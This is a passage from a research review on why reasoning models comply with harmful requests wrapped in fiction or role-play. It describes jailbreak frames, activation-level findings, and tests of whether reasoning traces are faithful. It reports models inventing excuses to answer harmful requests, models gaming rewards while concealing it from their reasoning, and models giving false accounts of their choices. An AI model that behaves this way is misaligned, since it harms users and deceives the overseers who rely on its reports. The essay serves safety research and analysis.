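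Its content does seem to matter, though. Yan and colleagues identified three habits, which they call effort-minimising patterns, in both mathematics and answers to harmful requests: looking for confirmation of a first idea without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following only part of the instructions. The first often involves assuming something convenient, as a model also does when it decides that the user must be a novelist.

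The first of two tests of these habits used a prefill, which is text that experimenters place at the start of a model's reasoning for it to continue. Prefills that expressed one of the habits raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models. This is not very surprising, since reasoning that starts with a promise not to re-examine the request is likely to continue toward answering it.

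The training material in the second test contained nothing harmful. Yan and colleagues took worked solutions to school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the reasoning, either to include the lazy habits or to remove them. All eight models gave more harmful answers after training on the lazy versions, by about 15 points on average. Five of the eight gave fewer harmful answers after training on the cleaned versions, but the average still rose by about 2 points because Mixtral-8x7B got 29 points worse. Training on the same kind of problem made almost no difference when the models only had to copy text.

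Yan and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. They found the neurons most active when a model refuses and set their activations to zero. Harmful answers rose by 13 points on average, while doing the same to random neurons lowered them by 2. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 points, compared with 7 for random neurons. Refusing and calculating seem to share some neurons, so training for one could damage the other.

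To measure this conflict, they compared each model before and after training. Let *a* be the average amount by which activity in the refusal neurons shrank on harmful requests, and *b* the average amount by which it grew on mathematics problems. Their score is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which is high only if both changes are large. In Qwen3-4B, the score closely tracked the rate of harmful answers over eight saved stages of training (a correlation of 0.89). In Phi3.5-Mini, the correlation was only 0.30.

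Yan and colleagues treat the effect as a kind of forgetting. This is in some tension with Yong and Bach's account, which distinguishes self-jailbreaking from simple forgetting because their models still recognise harm and reason their way to answering anyway. The two accounts are compatible if training on mathematics leaves a model's knowledge of harm intact but makes it less likely to refuse. Such a model would tend to write excuses, and these could still push it further towards answering.

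### The Raine lawsuit

In a San Francisco lawsuit, Matthew and Maria Raine hold OpenAI responsible for the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT itself proposed a writing purpose as grounds on which it could answer his questions. The allegation remains unproven. If it is true, Adam learned from the model which frame would work and could include it in his next request. It would still be weaker evidence of a learned norm than it first appears, because OpenAI's own rules treat creative work as a context that can make sensitive material appropriate. A judge coordinated the case with 12 others in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco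 Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### A norm about fiction, or any reason that works?

Most of this evidence suggests that models look for any reason to continue, whether or not it involves fiction. A model applying a norm about fiction should cite it when something suggests a story. The models that Yong and Bach tested invented the story themselves, and just as readily invented a student, a security tester or a country with different laws. Howe and Carroll's models produced reasons for opposite conclusions, and Yan and colleagues increased harmful answers by teaching models bad habits in arithmetic.

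Training on mathematics might teach a model to search this way, if the habit of getting past obstacles in hard problems carries over to its own reluctance. None of the three studies tests this directly.

Someone could test whether a model searches for excuses by ruling them out one at a time. The pupil could ask for the forged note and add that it isn't for a story. A model that had relied on fictional licence should then refuse more often. A model that searches for excuses would switch to another, such as a lesson on forgery, and comply about as often as before. If the pupil also ruled out a lesson, that model would have to find a third excuse.

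Even if the models search for excuses, they may have learned which ones count as acceptable. Before complying, they wrote things that people at least sometimes accept as reasons, and the s1.1 models apparently did not get these from their new training examples. Yong and Bach also added excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful requests for ordinary Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which then gave harmful answers more often. Those models had not been through the extra reasoning training, so they must already have been responsive to such reasons. The most likely explanation is that earlier training taught models a set of acceptable reasons, including fiction, and that later training encouraged them to use these reasons. However, the experiment pooled all the excuses, so it can't show how much of the effect came from fiction.

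## Does the frame hide the harm from the model?

In the role-play jailbreaks that researchers have examined most closely, the frame mostly does not hide the harm from the model. The model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the frame gets the model to comply.

Fictional licence excuses a harm, and a model can only excuse a harm that it recognises. To apply the licence to Tom's note, a model must recognise that the note is a usable forgery and then treat it as permitted. If the story stops the model from noticing the forgery, the model is making a mistake rather than applying a norm. Traces don't always record whether a model recognised the harm, so researchers compare activations instead.

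### How researchers compare activations

Researchers use the same kind of average difference as Yong and Bach. They take a model's average activations (the numbers its layers produce for each token) on harmful requests and subtract its average activations on harmless ones. The result is a direction for harm. They can then add this direction to an activation or remove it to test whether it influences the answer or is only correlated with it.

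These models process tokens from left to right, so an activation reflects only the current token and the ones before it. The position at which researchers measure activations therefore matters. In a chat prompt, a few tokens between the request and the answer mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Much of the evidence comes from comparing activations at the end of the request with those at the start of the answer.

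### Two signals in two places

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, started from the observation that models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers after the request were missing. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker, using harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

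At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last marker, they lay closer to harmless requests it had also accepted. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

Each position gives its own direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no.

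They then looked at jailbreak prompts, where the refusal signal was weak overall but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some jailbreaks. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text. In the 25% that the detector missed, the harm may have been hidden from the model.

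In a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may directly produce words that express refusal rather than represent a decision to decline. If so, a jailbreak that weakens this direction makes the model less likely to open with an apology, which is a much smaller change than making it judge the request acceptable.

### Personas, rewritten requests and code

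*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they affected the two signals differently. Giving the model a persona without limits suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewriting the request in innocent-looking language suppressed the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as a programming task suppressed both. The separation was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B.

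The pupil's request for a scene about Tom adds a character, as the persona does, but it also changes the wording, as the rewritten request does, by replacing "write me a note" with "write a scene that includes a note". This change could make the forgery harder to recognise, so evidence from persona attacks may not apply to the pupil's request.

Recognition of harm can also return once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, when the model was already complying, and found strong signals of both harmfulness and refusal for the persona and rewriting attacks. In the pupil's case, the model might miss the forgery when it reads the request and register it only while writing the note. If so, a licence could not explain why it started writing.

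Their training method, also called HARC, teaches a model to activate the two signals together on harmful requests, both when it reads them and when it answers. It lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. One of the four was DeepInception, which Chowdhury and colleagues group with persona and fictional-scenario attacks. Its success rate fell from 24.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% in Qwen.

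The method can only strengthen a harmfulness signal that already exists, so this result suggests DeepInception does not completely hide the harm. But ordinary training on the same refusal examples also lowered DeepInception's success rate to 9.0% in both models, so most of the improvement did not require linking the signals. Chua and colleagues did not report how DeepInception affects the two signals before training.

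### Measuring the safety relay

Chowdhury and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on role-play. They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 400 from the HarmBench benchmark, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They placed both versions in four role-play settings: an academic analysis of threats, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (an authorised simulation of an attack) and a historical case study.

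Their measure compares two differences. Let **r** be the average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts, without the frame. Let **d** be the same difference with the frame. The score is

(**d** · **r**) / ‖**r**‖²

where **d** · **r** is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add the results) and ‖**r**‖² is the squared length of **r**. A score of 1 means that the original difference is still there at full strength, and a score of 0 means that none of it remains in that direction.

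Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the score works. Suppose **r** = (2, 1), which has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5. If **d** = (2, 0), the dot product is 4 and the score is 4/5 = 0.8. If **d** = (0.2, 0.1), the dot product is 0.5 and the score is 0.1, because the difference has shrunk to a tenth of its length. The score is also 0.1 if **d** = (1, −1.5), which is nearly as long as **r** but almost at a right angle to it. A low score can therefore mean that the difference has shrunk, that it has turned, or both.

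Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score at the request and at the markers that introduce the answer, with a separate **r** for each. They also separated the requests that the model stopped refusing when the frame was added from those it still refused. The table gives their AdvBench results, averaged over the four settings, with scores from the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Refusal without frame | Refusal with frame | Score at request, refusal lost | Score at answer start, refusal lost | Score at answer start, refusal kept |
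|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | No refusals left |

Across both benchmarks, the frames lowered refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. At the request, most of the difference between harmful and harmless remained, and about as much remained whether or not the model then refused. At the start of the answer, much less remained, and the score was lower when the model complied. HarmBench showed the same pattern, which Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation.

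Most of the drop occurred because the difference shrank. On AdvBench, the difference at the start of the answer kept only 17–29% of its original length, and its direction also changed noticeably. Some comparisons are based on very few refusals, such as four for Llama in the academic setting, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded small groups.

### Restoring refusal from inside

These scores show only a correlation, so Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations. They left the prompt unchanged and, at the start of the answer, added **r** − **d**, the part of the difference that the frame had removed. With the best settings, Llama then refused every AdvBench request that the frame had stopped it from refusing. Results elsewhere varied; in Qwen3, the edit raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points in the red-team setting but by only 0.2 in the military one. The researchers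 built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the best results are probably too optimistic.

In a second experiment, the researchers calculated the edits from one set of requests and tested them on another. They left the persona out of prompts both with and without the scenario, and shifted activations towards the average for prompts without it. This lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Since Gemma then refused almost everything, the edit may have made it more reluctant in general, without necessarily restoring the influence of harm in particular.

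A narrower edit in Llama seems more selective. Replacing the output of three attention heads with their output when the scenario is absent lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised refusal of harmless requests by only 0.4. However, there was little helpfulness for the edit to damage, because before the edit only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests were useful and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. It is also unclear whether the edit works by changing the difference that the score measures.

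### How close is this to fiction?

In each of the four settings, the model plays a professional with a respectable reason to discuss attacks, and none of the settings is a story. This is closer to Bandura's moral justification than to "it is only a story". A frame that weakens refusal this way might appeal to expertise, authority or a good cause, none of which is fictional licence.

The scenario also did little by itself. In three of the models, harmful compliance averaged 13.9% for the request alone, 19.3% with only the scenario added and 26.4% with only the closing instructions added. It rose to 65.8% with both, and to 80.2% with the persona as well. If the scenario excused the harm, we might expect it to have a larger effect alone. But the scenario may give permission that makes little difference until something in the prompt demands the harmful detail, and these figures can't rule that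 out.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested one distinction that a licence might depend on, between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Llama refused all the sampled requests worded as carrying out the activity, but complied with 53–81% of those worded as analysis. Copying the output of the three scenario heads from a carrying-out prompt into an analysis prompt lowered compliance by 44 to 59 points. But copying it between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed compliance, by as much as 25 points. The heads therefore respond to wording, and may not represent the distinction itself.

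The setup partly accounts for the high score at the request. Text after the request can't affect activations at the request, because the model hasn't read it yet, so the closing instructions can't hide the harm at that point. The persona and the start of the scenario come earlier and could hide it, so the high score is more informative about them. The frame also leaves the wording of the request unchanged, whereas a pupil who turns the note into a scene changes what the model is asked to write.

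In the main comparison, the Llama and Qwen models received a short system message with the plain requests but not with the framed ones, so removing that message could also have caused part of the change. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, which makes this less worrying, but it is only one model.

Most of the runs also had no reasoning trace. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 still complied with about 90% of the framed requests, and its scores showed a similar drop. But the researchers measured those scores before the trace began, so the link was already weak before the model could write an excuse. Whether an excuse would weaken it further remains open, though Yong and Bach's work on perceived harmfulness suggests it might.

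### Recognising harm or recognising words

All of this assumes that a direction separating harmful from harmless requests represents harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that. They trained probes to detect malicious requests from activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the datasets they had learned from, but a method that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well.

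The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these harmless versions. Rephrasing the harmless versions restored accuracy to 83–100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words.

Chowdhury and colleagues' matched pairs deal with part of this problem, because both versions of a request have the same form. They don't control for alarming words, which appear more often in the harmful version and remain when the request is placed inside a frame. The score at the request could therefore stay high even if the model registered only the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, because adding their direction changed the model's answers when they asked about harm. But they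 showed this with plain requests, and a licence requires the model to understand the harm of a request inside a frame.

### Weak links without any norm

If the activations do represent harm, the results fit fictional licence well. The model would be representing the harm while the frame stopped it from leading to refusal, just as a reader can see that Macbeth commits murder without blaming Shakespeare. But several things that offer no excuse also weaken refusal.

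Multiple-choice questions are the clearest example. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, either open-ended or with four options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused when open-ended. For those questions, the cosine similarity between Llama-3.1-8B's activations and its refusal direction was about 0.11–0.12 in the open-ended version and 0.035–0.038 with options, close to the figure of about 0.03 for harmless questions.

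The instruction to answer with a letter was enough to cause this. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The effect was small, and weaker in Qwen3-8B, but it suggests that producing an answer in a required format competes with refusing. The role-play frames also end with instructions about the task and output, which contributed a lot to compliance.

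A prefill can have a similar effect by starting the answer for the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a detector reading a small Qwen model's activations still caught every harmful request under such an attack, with no false alarms. The model complied even though the harm was readable in its activations and there was no story to excuse it. Adding the harm direction restored 71–83% of refusals in the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless requests.

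Reasoning models may also lose the signal because of how they open a trace. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that their final layers strongly favour starting with a word such as "Okay", which overrides safety-related representations until the trace is under way. This happened whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer, so the opening word doesn't determine the outcome.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that in some poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal stays about as high as in safer models during reasoning, then drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. If an excuse in the middle of the reasoning trace removed the refusal, the signal should fall around that point. These measurements cover harmful requests in general, so the pattern could differ for stories.

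There is little evidence about fiction in particular, and some of it suggests that a fictional frame doesn't act as a licence. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks and studied how its activations changed. They found one dominant direction for refusal and smaller directions, for features such as hypothetical narrative and role-playing, that helped to shape it. Removing certain trigger words from harmful requests weakened the smaller directions, and the model stopped refusing the requests. This suggests that the model had learned to treat a fictional frame as a warning sign. A model can evidently represent a fictional frame separately from refusal, and training can influence whether the frame makes refusal more or less likely.

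### Looking for permission

For a model to treat fiction as a licence, it must judge that the harmful act is permissible here, in addition to making judgements about harm and refusal. None of these studies looked for that judgement, so their results can't distinguish a model that thinks the pupil's story excuses the note from one that notices the forgery and writes the note because the prompt asked for a full text.

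Researchers could use the same methods to look for a representation of permissibility. They would need pairs of cases with the same harm, only one of which people excuse, such as a surgeon and an attacker making the same cut. The average difference in the model's activations between the excused and unexcused cases would give a candidate direction for permissibility. Researchers would then have to check that this direction also works for cases with different topics and wording, to guard against the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

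They could then compare the note on its own, in Tom's story, and in plain instructions of the same length. If fictional licence is the cause, the story should move the model towards permissibility more than the plain instructions do, and removing that shift should restore refusal. If the story and the instructions weaken refusal equally and neither changes permissibility, the model is probably just following the prompt.

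## How can one test whether a stated reason caused the answer?

People often give confident explanations of their own behaviour that turn out to be wrong. In one study, passers-by judging a row of clothing heavily favoured whichever item was furthest to the right, even though the researchers had shuffled the items. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the passers-by gave plenty of reasons for their choices, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly all of them denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

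Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued from a large body of evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they did something, people rely on a general theory of what usually causes that sort of behaviour. On this view, even correct explanations are inferred from this theory, so they tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

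Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which a justification changed what people did but not what they reported. In one, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then had to repeat it. Some heard that the research was very important, others that the experimenter was more or less just curious. The second group learned faster and had a weaker physical reaction to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they had justified taking the shocks by deciding the shocks weren't very painful. But they didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the first group did.

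*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of the clothing study is wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that one pair of stockings seemed nicer without knowing why.

A model's reasoning trace raises similar doubts, but unlike a shopper, a model can be rerun from the same point with one sentence changed.

### A true statement that has no effect

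A faithful trace includes the factors that produced the answer, but the third claim of the hypothesis is about whether the excuse itself had an effect. Suppose the pupil asks for the scene about Tom. The model writes in its trace that the note is only for a story, then supplies the note. This could have happened in three ways.

Writing the sentence may have made the model more likely to comply. Or the story may have caused the sentence and the compliance separately, so that the model would have supplied the note even without the sentence. It is also possible that the model was already going to comply and added the excuse afterwards.

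If the story caused both the sentence and the answer, the trace is faithful, since it mentions the story and the story affected the answer. But the sentence itself had no effect on the answer, so the third claim is false. A study can therefore find that traces are faithful without showing that excuses affect answers.

Two kinds of experiment help to test whether a model's excuse caused it to comply. Experimenters can delete the excuse and see whether the model still complies, or they can edit the model's activations to change its decision and see whether the excuse changes too.

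| What happened | After deleting the excuse | After reversing the decision internally |
|---|---|---|
| The excuse caused the compliance | Compliance falls | The excuse can stay the same |
| The story caused both | Compliance stays the same | The excuse stays the same |
| The decision came first | Compliance stays the same | The excuse changes or disappears |

In real cases, a stated reason can contribute to an answer that the model was already inclined to give. The model that Yong and Bach studied most closely leaned towards compliance before it wrote anything, and its excuses then strengthened that leaning.

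### Splitting the effect of a frame

To find out how much of a frame's effect runs through the trace, experimenters have to vary the frame and the trace separately. Let Y(f, t) be the rate at which the model complies with frame f and trace t. Here f is 0 for the plain request and 1 for the framed one, t₀ is the trace the model writes for the plain request, and t₁ is the trace it writes for the framed one. The total effect of the frame is then

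Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) = [Y(1, t₀) − Y(0, t₀)] + [Y(1, t₁) − Y(1, t₀)]

The first bracket measures the effect of adding the frame while keeping the plain trace, which is the effect that bypasses the trace. The second measures the effect of then replacing the plain trace with the framed one, which is the effect that runs through the trace.

In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 10% of plain requests and 70% of framed ones, so the total effect is 60 percentage points. When experimenters give it the framed requests with the traces from the plain requests, it complies with 55%. Of the total effect, 45 points (55 − 10) bypass the trace and 15 points (70 − 55) run through it.

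The split can depend on which swap comes first. Suppose the same model complies with 40% of plain requests when it receives the framed traces. Swapping the trace first then raises compliance by 30 points, and adding the frame raises it by the remaining 30. The trace now seems twice as important as before. This happens because the effects of the frame and the trace partly overlap, and the overlap is counted toward whichever is swapped first. A study should therefore report all four compliance rates.

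Even the 15 points are the effect of the whole trace, which also contains plans, facts and perhaps a warning. The excuse could account for none of them, all of them, or more than 15 if another sentence made the model less likely to comply.

### Transplanted traces

The calculation requires experimenters to pair a request with a trace the model would not have written for it. A trace written for the pupil's plain request would discuss a forged note to a school and never mention Tom. If experimenters place this trace under the request for a scene, the model might correct the omission in the next sentence, or it might follow the trace and ignore the story. Neither reaction is good evidence of how the model normally decides.

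The plain trace may also end with a decision to refuse. Transplanting it would then carry over that decision along with the reasoning, so a drop in compliance would be unsurprising.

Experimenters can reduce these problems by cutting off each trace before the decision appears. They can also calculate how likely the model was to write the transplanted text in response to the new request, and exclude traces it would almost never have written. As a check, they can also transplant a trace from a reworded version of the same story. If that alone changes the compliance rate, some of the measured effect comes from the mismatch between request and trace.

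The text used to replace a model's reasoning can also change the test's conclusion. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of its answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of each model's answers, although reasoning hardly improved average accuracy on those questions.

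A model can therefore reach its answer without its own reasoning and still follow misleading reasoning that someone else supplies. If experimenters plant an excuse in a trace and compliance rises, they have shown that an excuse can cause compliance, but not that the model's own excuses do.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, experimenters ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then look at the cases where the model switches to that answer when given the hint. Some switches may be random, but the hint must have influenced the rest, so it should appear in a faithful reasoning trace.

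Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is a well-known early test of this. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), gives 39% for DeepSeek R1. It adds that Claude's traces were about 1.4 times as long when they left out the hint, and often worked through the options one by one. A trace's length and apparent care therefore did not indicate that it was faithful. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

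Experimenters could use a story as the hint. They could run the pupil's two requests many times, find versions where the model refuses the plain request but complies with the story, and count the traces that give the story as a reason for complying. They shouldn't count traces that mention the story only to describe the task. A high count would show that the traces are faithful about the story, but not whether the sentence about the story in the trace had any effect on the answer.

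### Planting a reason in the trace

A prefill tests whether a reason affects the answer, because experimenters write the reason themselves. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, asked three open reasoning models for 50 kinds of ranked list, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose lists where the models almost always included a certain item, like Einstein in the list of scientists. They then started the model's trace with a first-person statement that it should leave that item out.

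The statement gave either an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, or a milder one, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name. Hao and colleagues ran every list 100 times per model in each condition. Afterwards they asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Item included, no planted reason | Item included, extreme reason | Item included, mild reason | Extreme reason reported later | Mild reason reported later |
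|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly had a large effect, so a trace can affect the answer. But that text also included an order. A sentence like "The note is only for a story" gives a reason but no order, so it might have a much smaller effect. To measure what the reason contributes, experimenters would have to compare an order that comes with a reason to the same order without one.

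In a small case study, Hao and colleagues moved the planted text from the model's trace to the user's message. The model then described leaving the item out as something the user wanted, whereas it had treated the omission as its own decision when the text was in its trace. A model that attributes a decision to the user in its trace may therefore only be recording where an instruction came from, rather than displacing responsibility.

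The models' later explanations fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory well. As a check, Hao and colleagues planted a reason that was plainly correct, such as leaving Newton off the list because he lived in an earlier century. The models reported these reasons more than 95% of the time. They reported mild reasons less often and extreme ones least, as we would expect if they were guessing at a plausible cause instead of looking back at their traces.

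Hao and colleagues interpret the pattern as concealment. They found that directions associated with sycophancy and dishonesty were active while the models made up other explanations. That interpretation may be right, but the Newton check can't settle it, because a model could give the correct reason for leaving out Newton without using its trace.

The reporting rates may also be somewhat low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question about each of the 30,000 answers with planted text, but DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 26–44% of its answers, so it had no omission to explain in those cases.

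### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids adding text to the trace that the model didn't write. Experimenters cut a trace just before the excuse and run the model from that point, say 200 times. Only some of the continuations will contain an excuse.

All 200 continuations start from identical text, so the model is in the same internal state at the cut, and random sampling determines which sentence comes next. Suppose the model complies in 80% of the continuations that begin with an excuse and 50% of those that don't. Any leaning towards compliance before the cut was equally strong in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

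The two groups can still differ in other ways. Instead of an excuse, the model might write that schools take forged notes seriously, and that sentence could lower compliance by itself. The model might also skip the excuse at the cut but make it three sentences later, so experimenters have to read the rest of each continuation. And if the excuse appears in 199 of the 200 continuations, experimenters have only one without it for comparison.

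Yong and Bach came close to this method when they rewrote sentences, but they measured the effect on internal signals, not on refusal. Researchers can also apply the method to traces that end in refusal or to logs of real incidents.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Probes can help test whether the decision came before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They used the average difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" cases to predict the answers to new questions.

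Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models and the range of their probe scores.

| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this statement about history contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
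| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |

The probes were weakest on logic, where the models often seem to work out the answer as they write. On the question about acceptable behaviour, which is the closest to fictional licence, the probe predicted the verdicts almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, and the reasoning didn't improve average accuracy. If models judge a forged note in a story the same way, they may reach the verdict before they write the argument in the trace.

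An answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it. If a question describes obviously rude behaviour, a probe could predict the answer just by detecting the rudeness.

Cox and colleagues therefore also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. Adding this direction to the model's activations while it reasoned and answered flipped its answers more often than adding an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the model invented a false premise to support its new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

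The invented premises suggest that the decision came first, since the reasons changed to fit the new answer. But the experimenters changed the activations at every token, including those of the answer itself, so they may have altered the reasons and the answer separately. Changing only the activations before the trace would be a cleaner test. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on a reasoning model, neither direction flipped many answers, so the result may not carry over to the models whose traces contain the excuses.

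Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined probes with hint tests. They gave small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. They called an answer "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, and "aligned" if it chose that option either way. They left out traces that mentioned the hint.

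A probe applied to the activations before the trace began distinguished motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the entire trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano. The early probe's task was harder when it also had to identify cases where the model would resist the hint. Its AUC was then between 0.65 and 0.82, clearly better than chance but still with many errors.

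These results show that something before the trace makes motivated answers more likely, but it need not be a decision. A model that is unsure of the answer is probably easier to sway, so the probe may be detecting uncertainty, and reasoning through the trace could still lead the model to the motivated answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say it is not yet known which features their probes rely on or whether those features have any causal role.

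They also found that results depend heavily on when the measurement is taken. On one set of questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option from Qwen's activations with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle and returned to 95% near the end. A researcher who measured only the middle would have concluded that the model had dropped the hint.

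### When the trace contains no excuse

If the model supplies the forged note and its trace never mentions the story as a reason, the story may still have influenced the answer, because training can remove such remarks from a trace without removing the behaviour behind them.

In an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The model sometimes took shortcuts known as reward hacking.

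During the run, terms associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure describes the wording of the traces, not the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have taken about 11 of them silently, without mentioning them. If the number of shortcuts then grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, it would have taken about 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought its behaviour had improved.

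Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

OpenAI had found something similar in 2025, according to Naru News. When the company penalised a model for discussing cheating in its reasoning, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and the discussion of cheating disappeared from its traces. In a different model, a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. What a trace mentions can therefore be very informative, but the absence of a mention proves little.

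A model can leave its cheating out of its reasoning trace even when training does not penalise the trace for its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their traces described honest attempts to solve the problem. The traces may have looked honest because that is closer to what the original models would have written.

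Some models can also control the content of their reasoning unusually well. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of them, and that outsiders didn't know this at release because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

This affects how to interpret counts of excuses, such as Qin and colleagues' counts for villains. Two models could depend equally on a story to comply but differ widely in how often they mention it, because their developers treated the reasoning traces differently during training.

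## Does changing the reasoning change whether the model complies?

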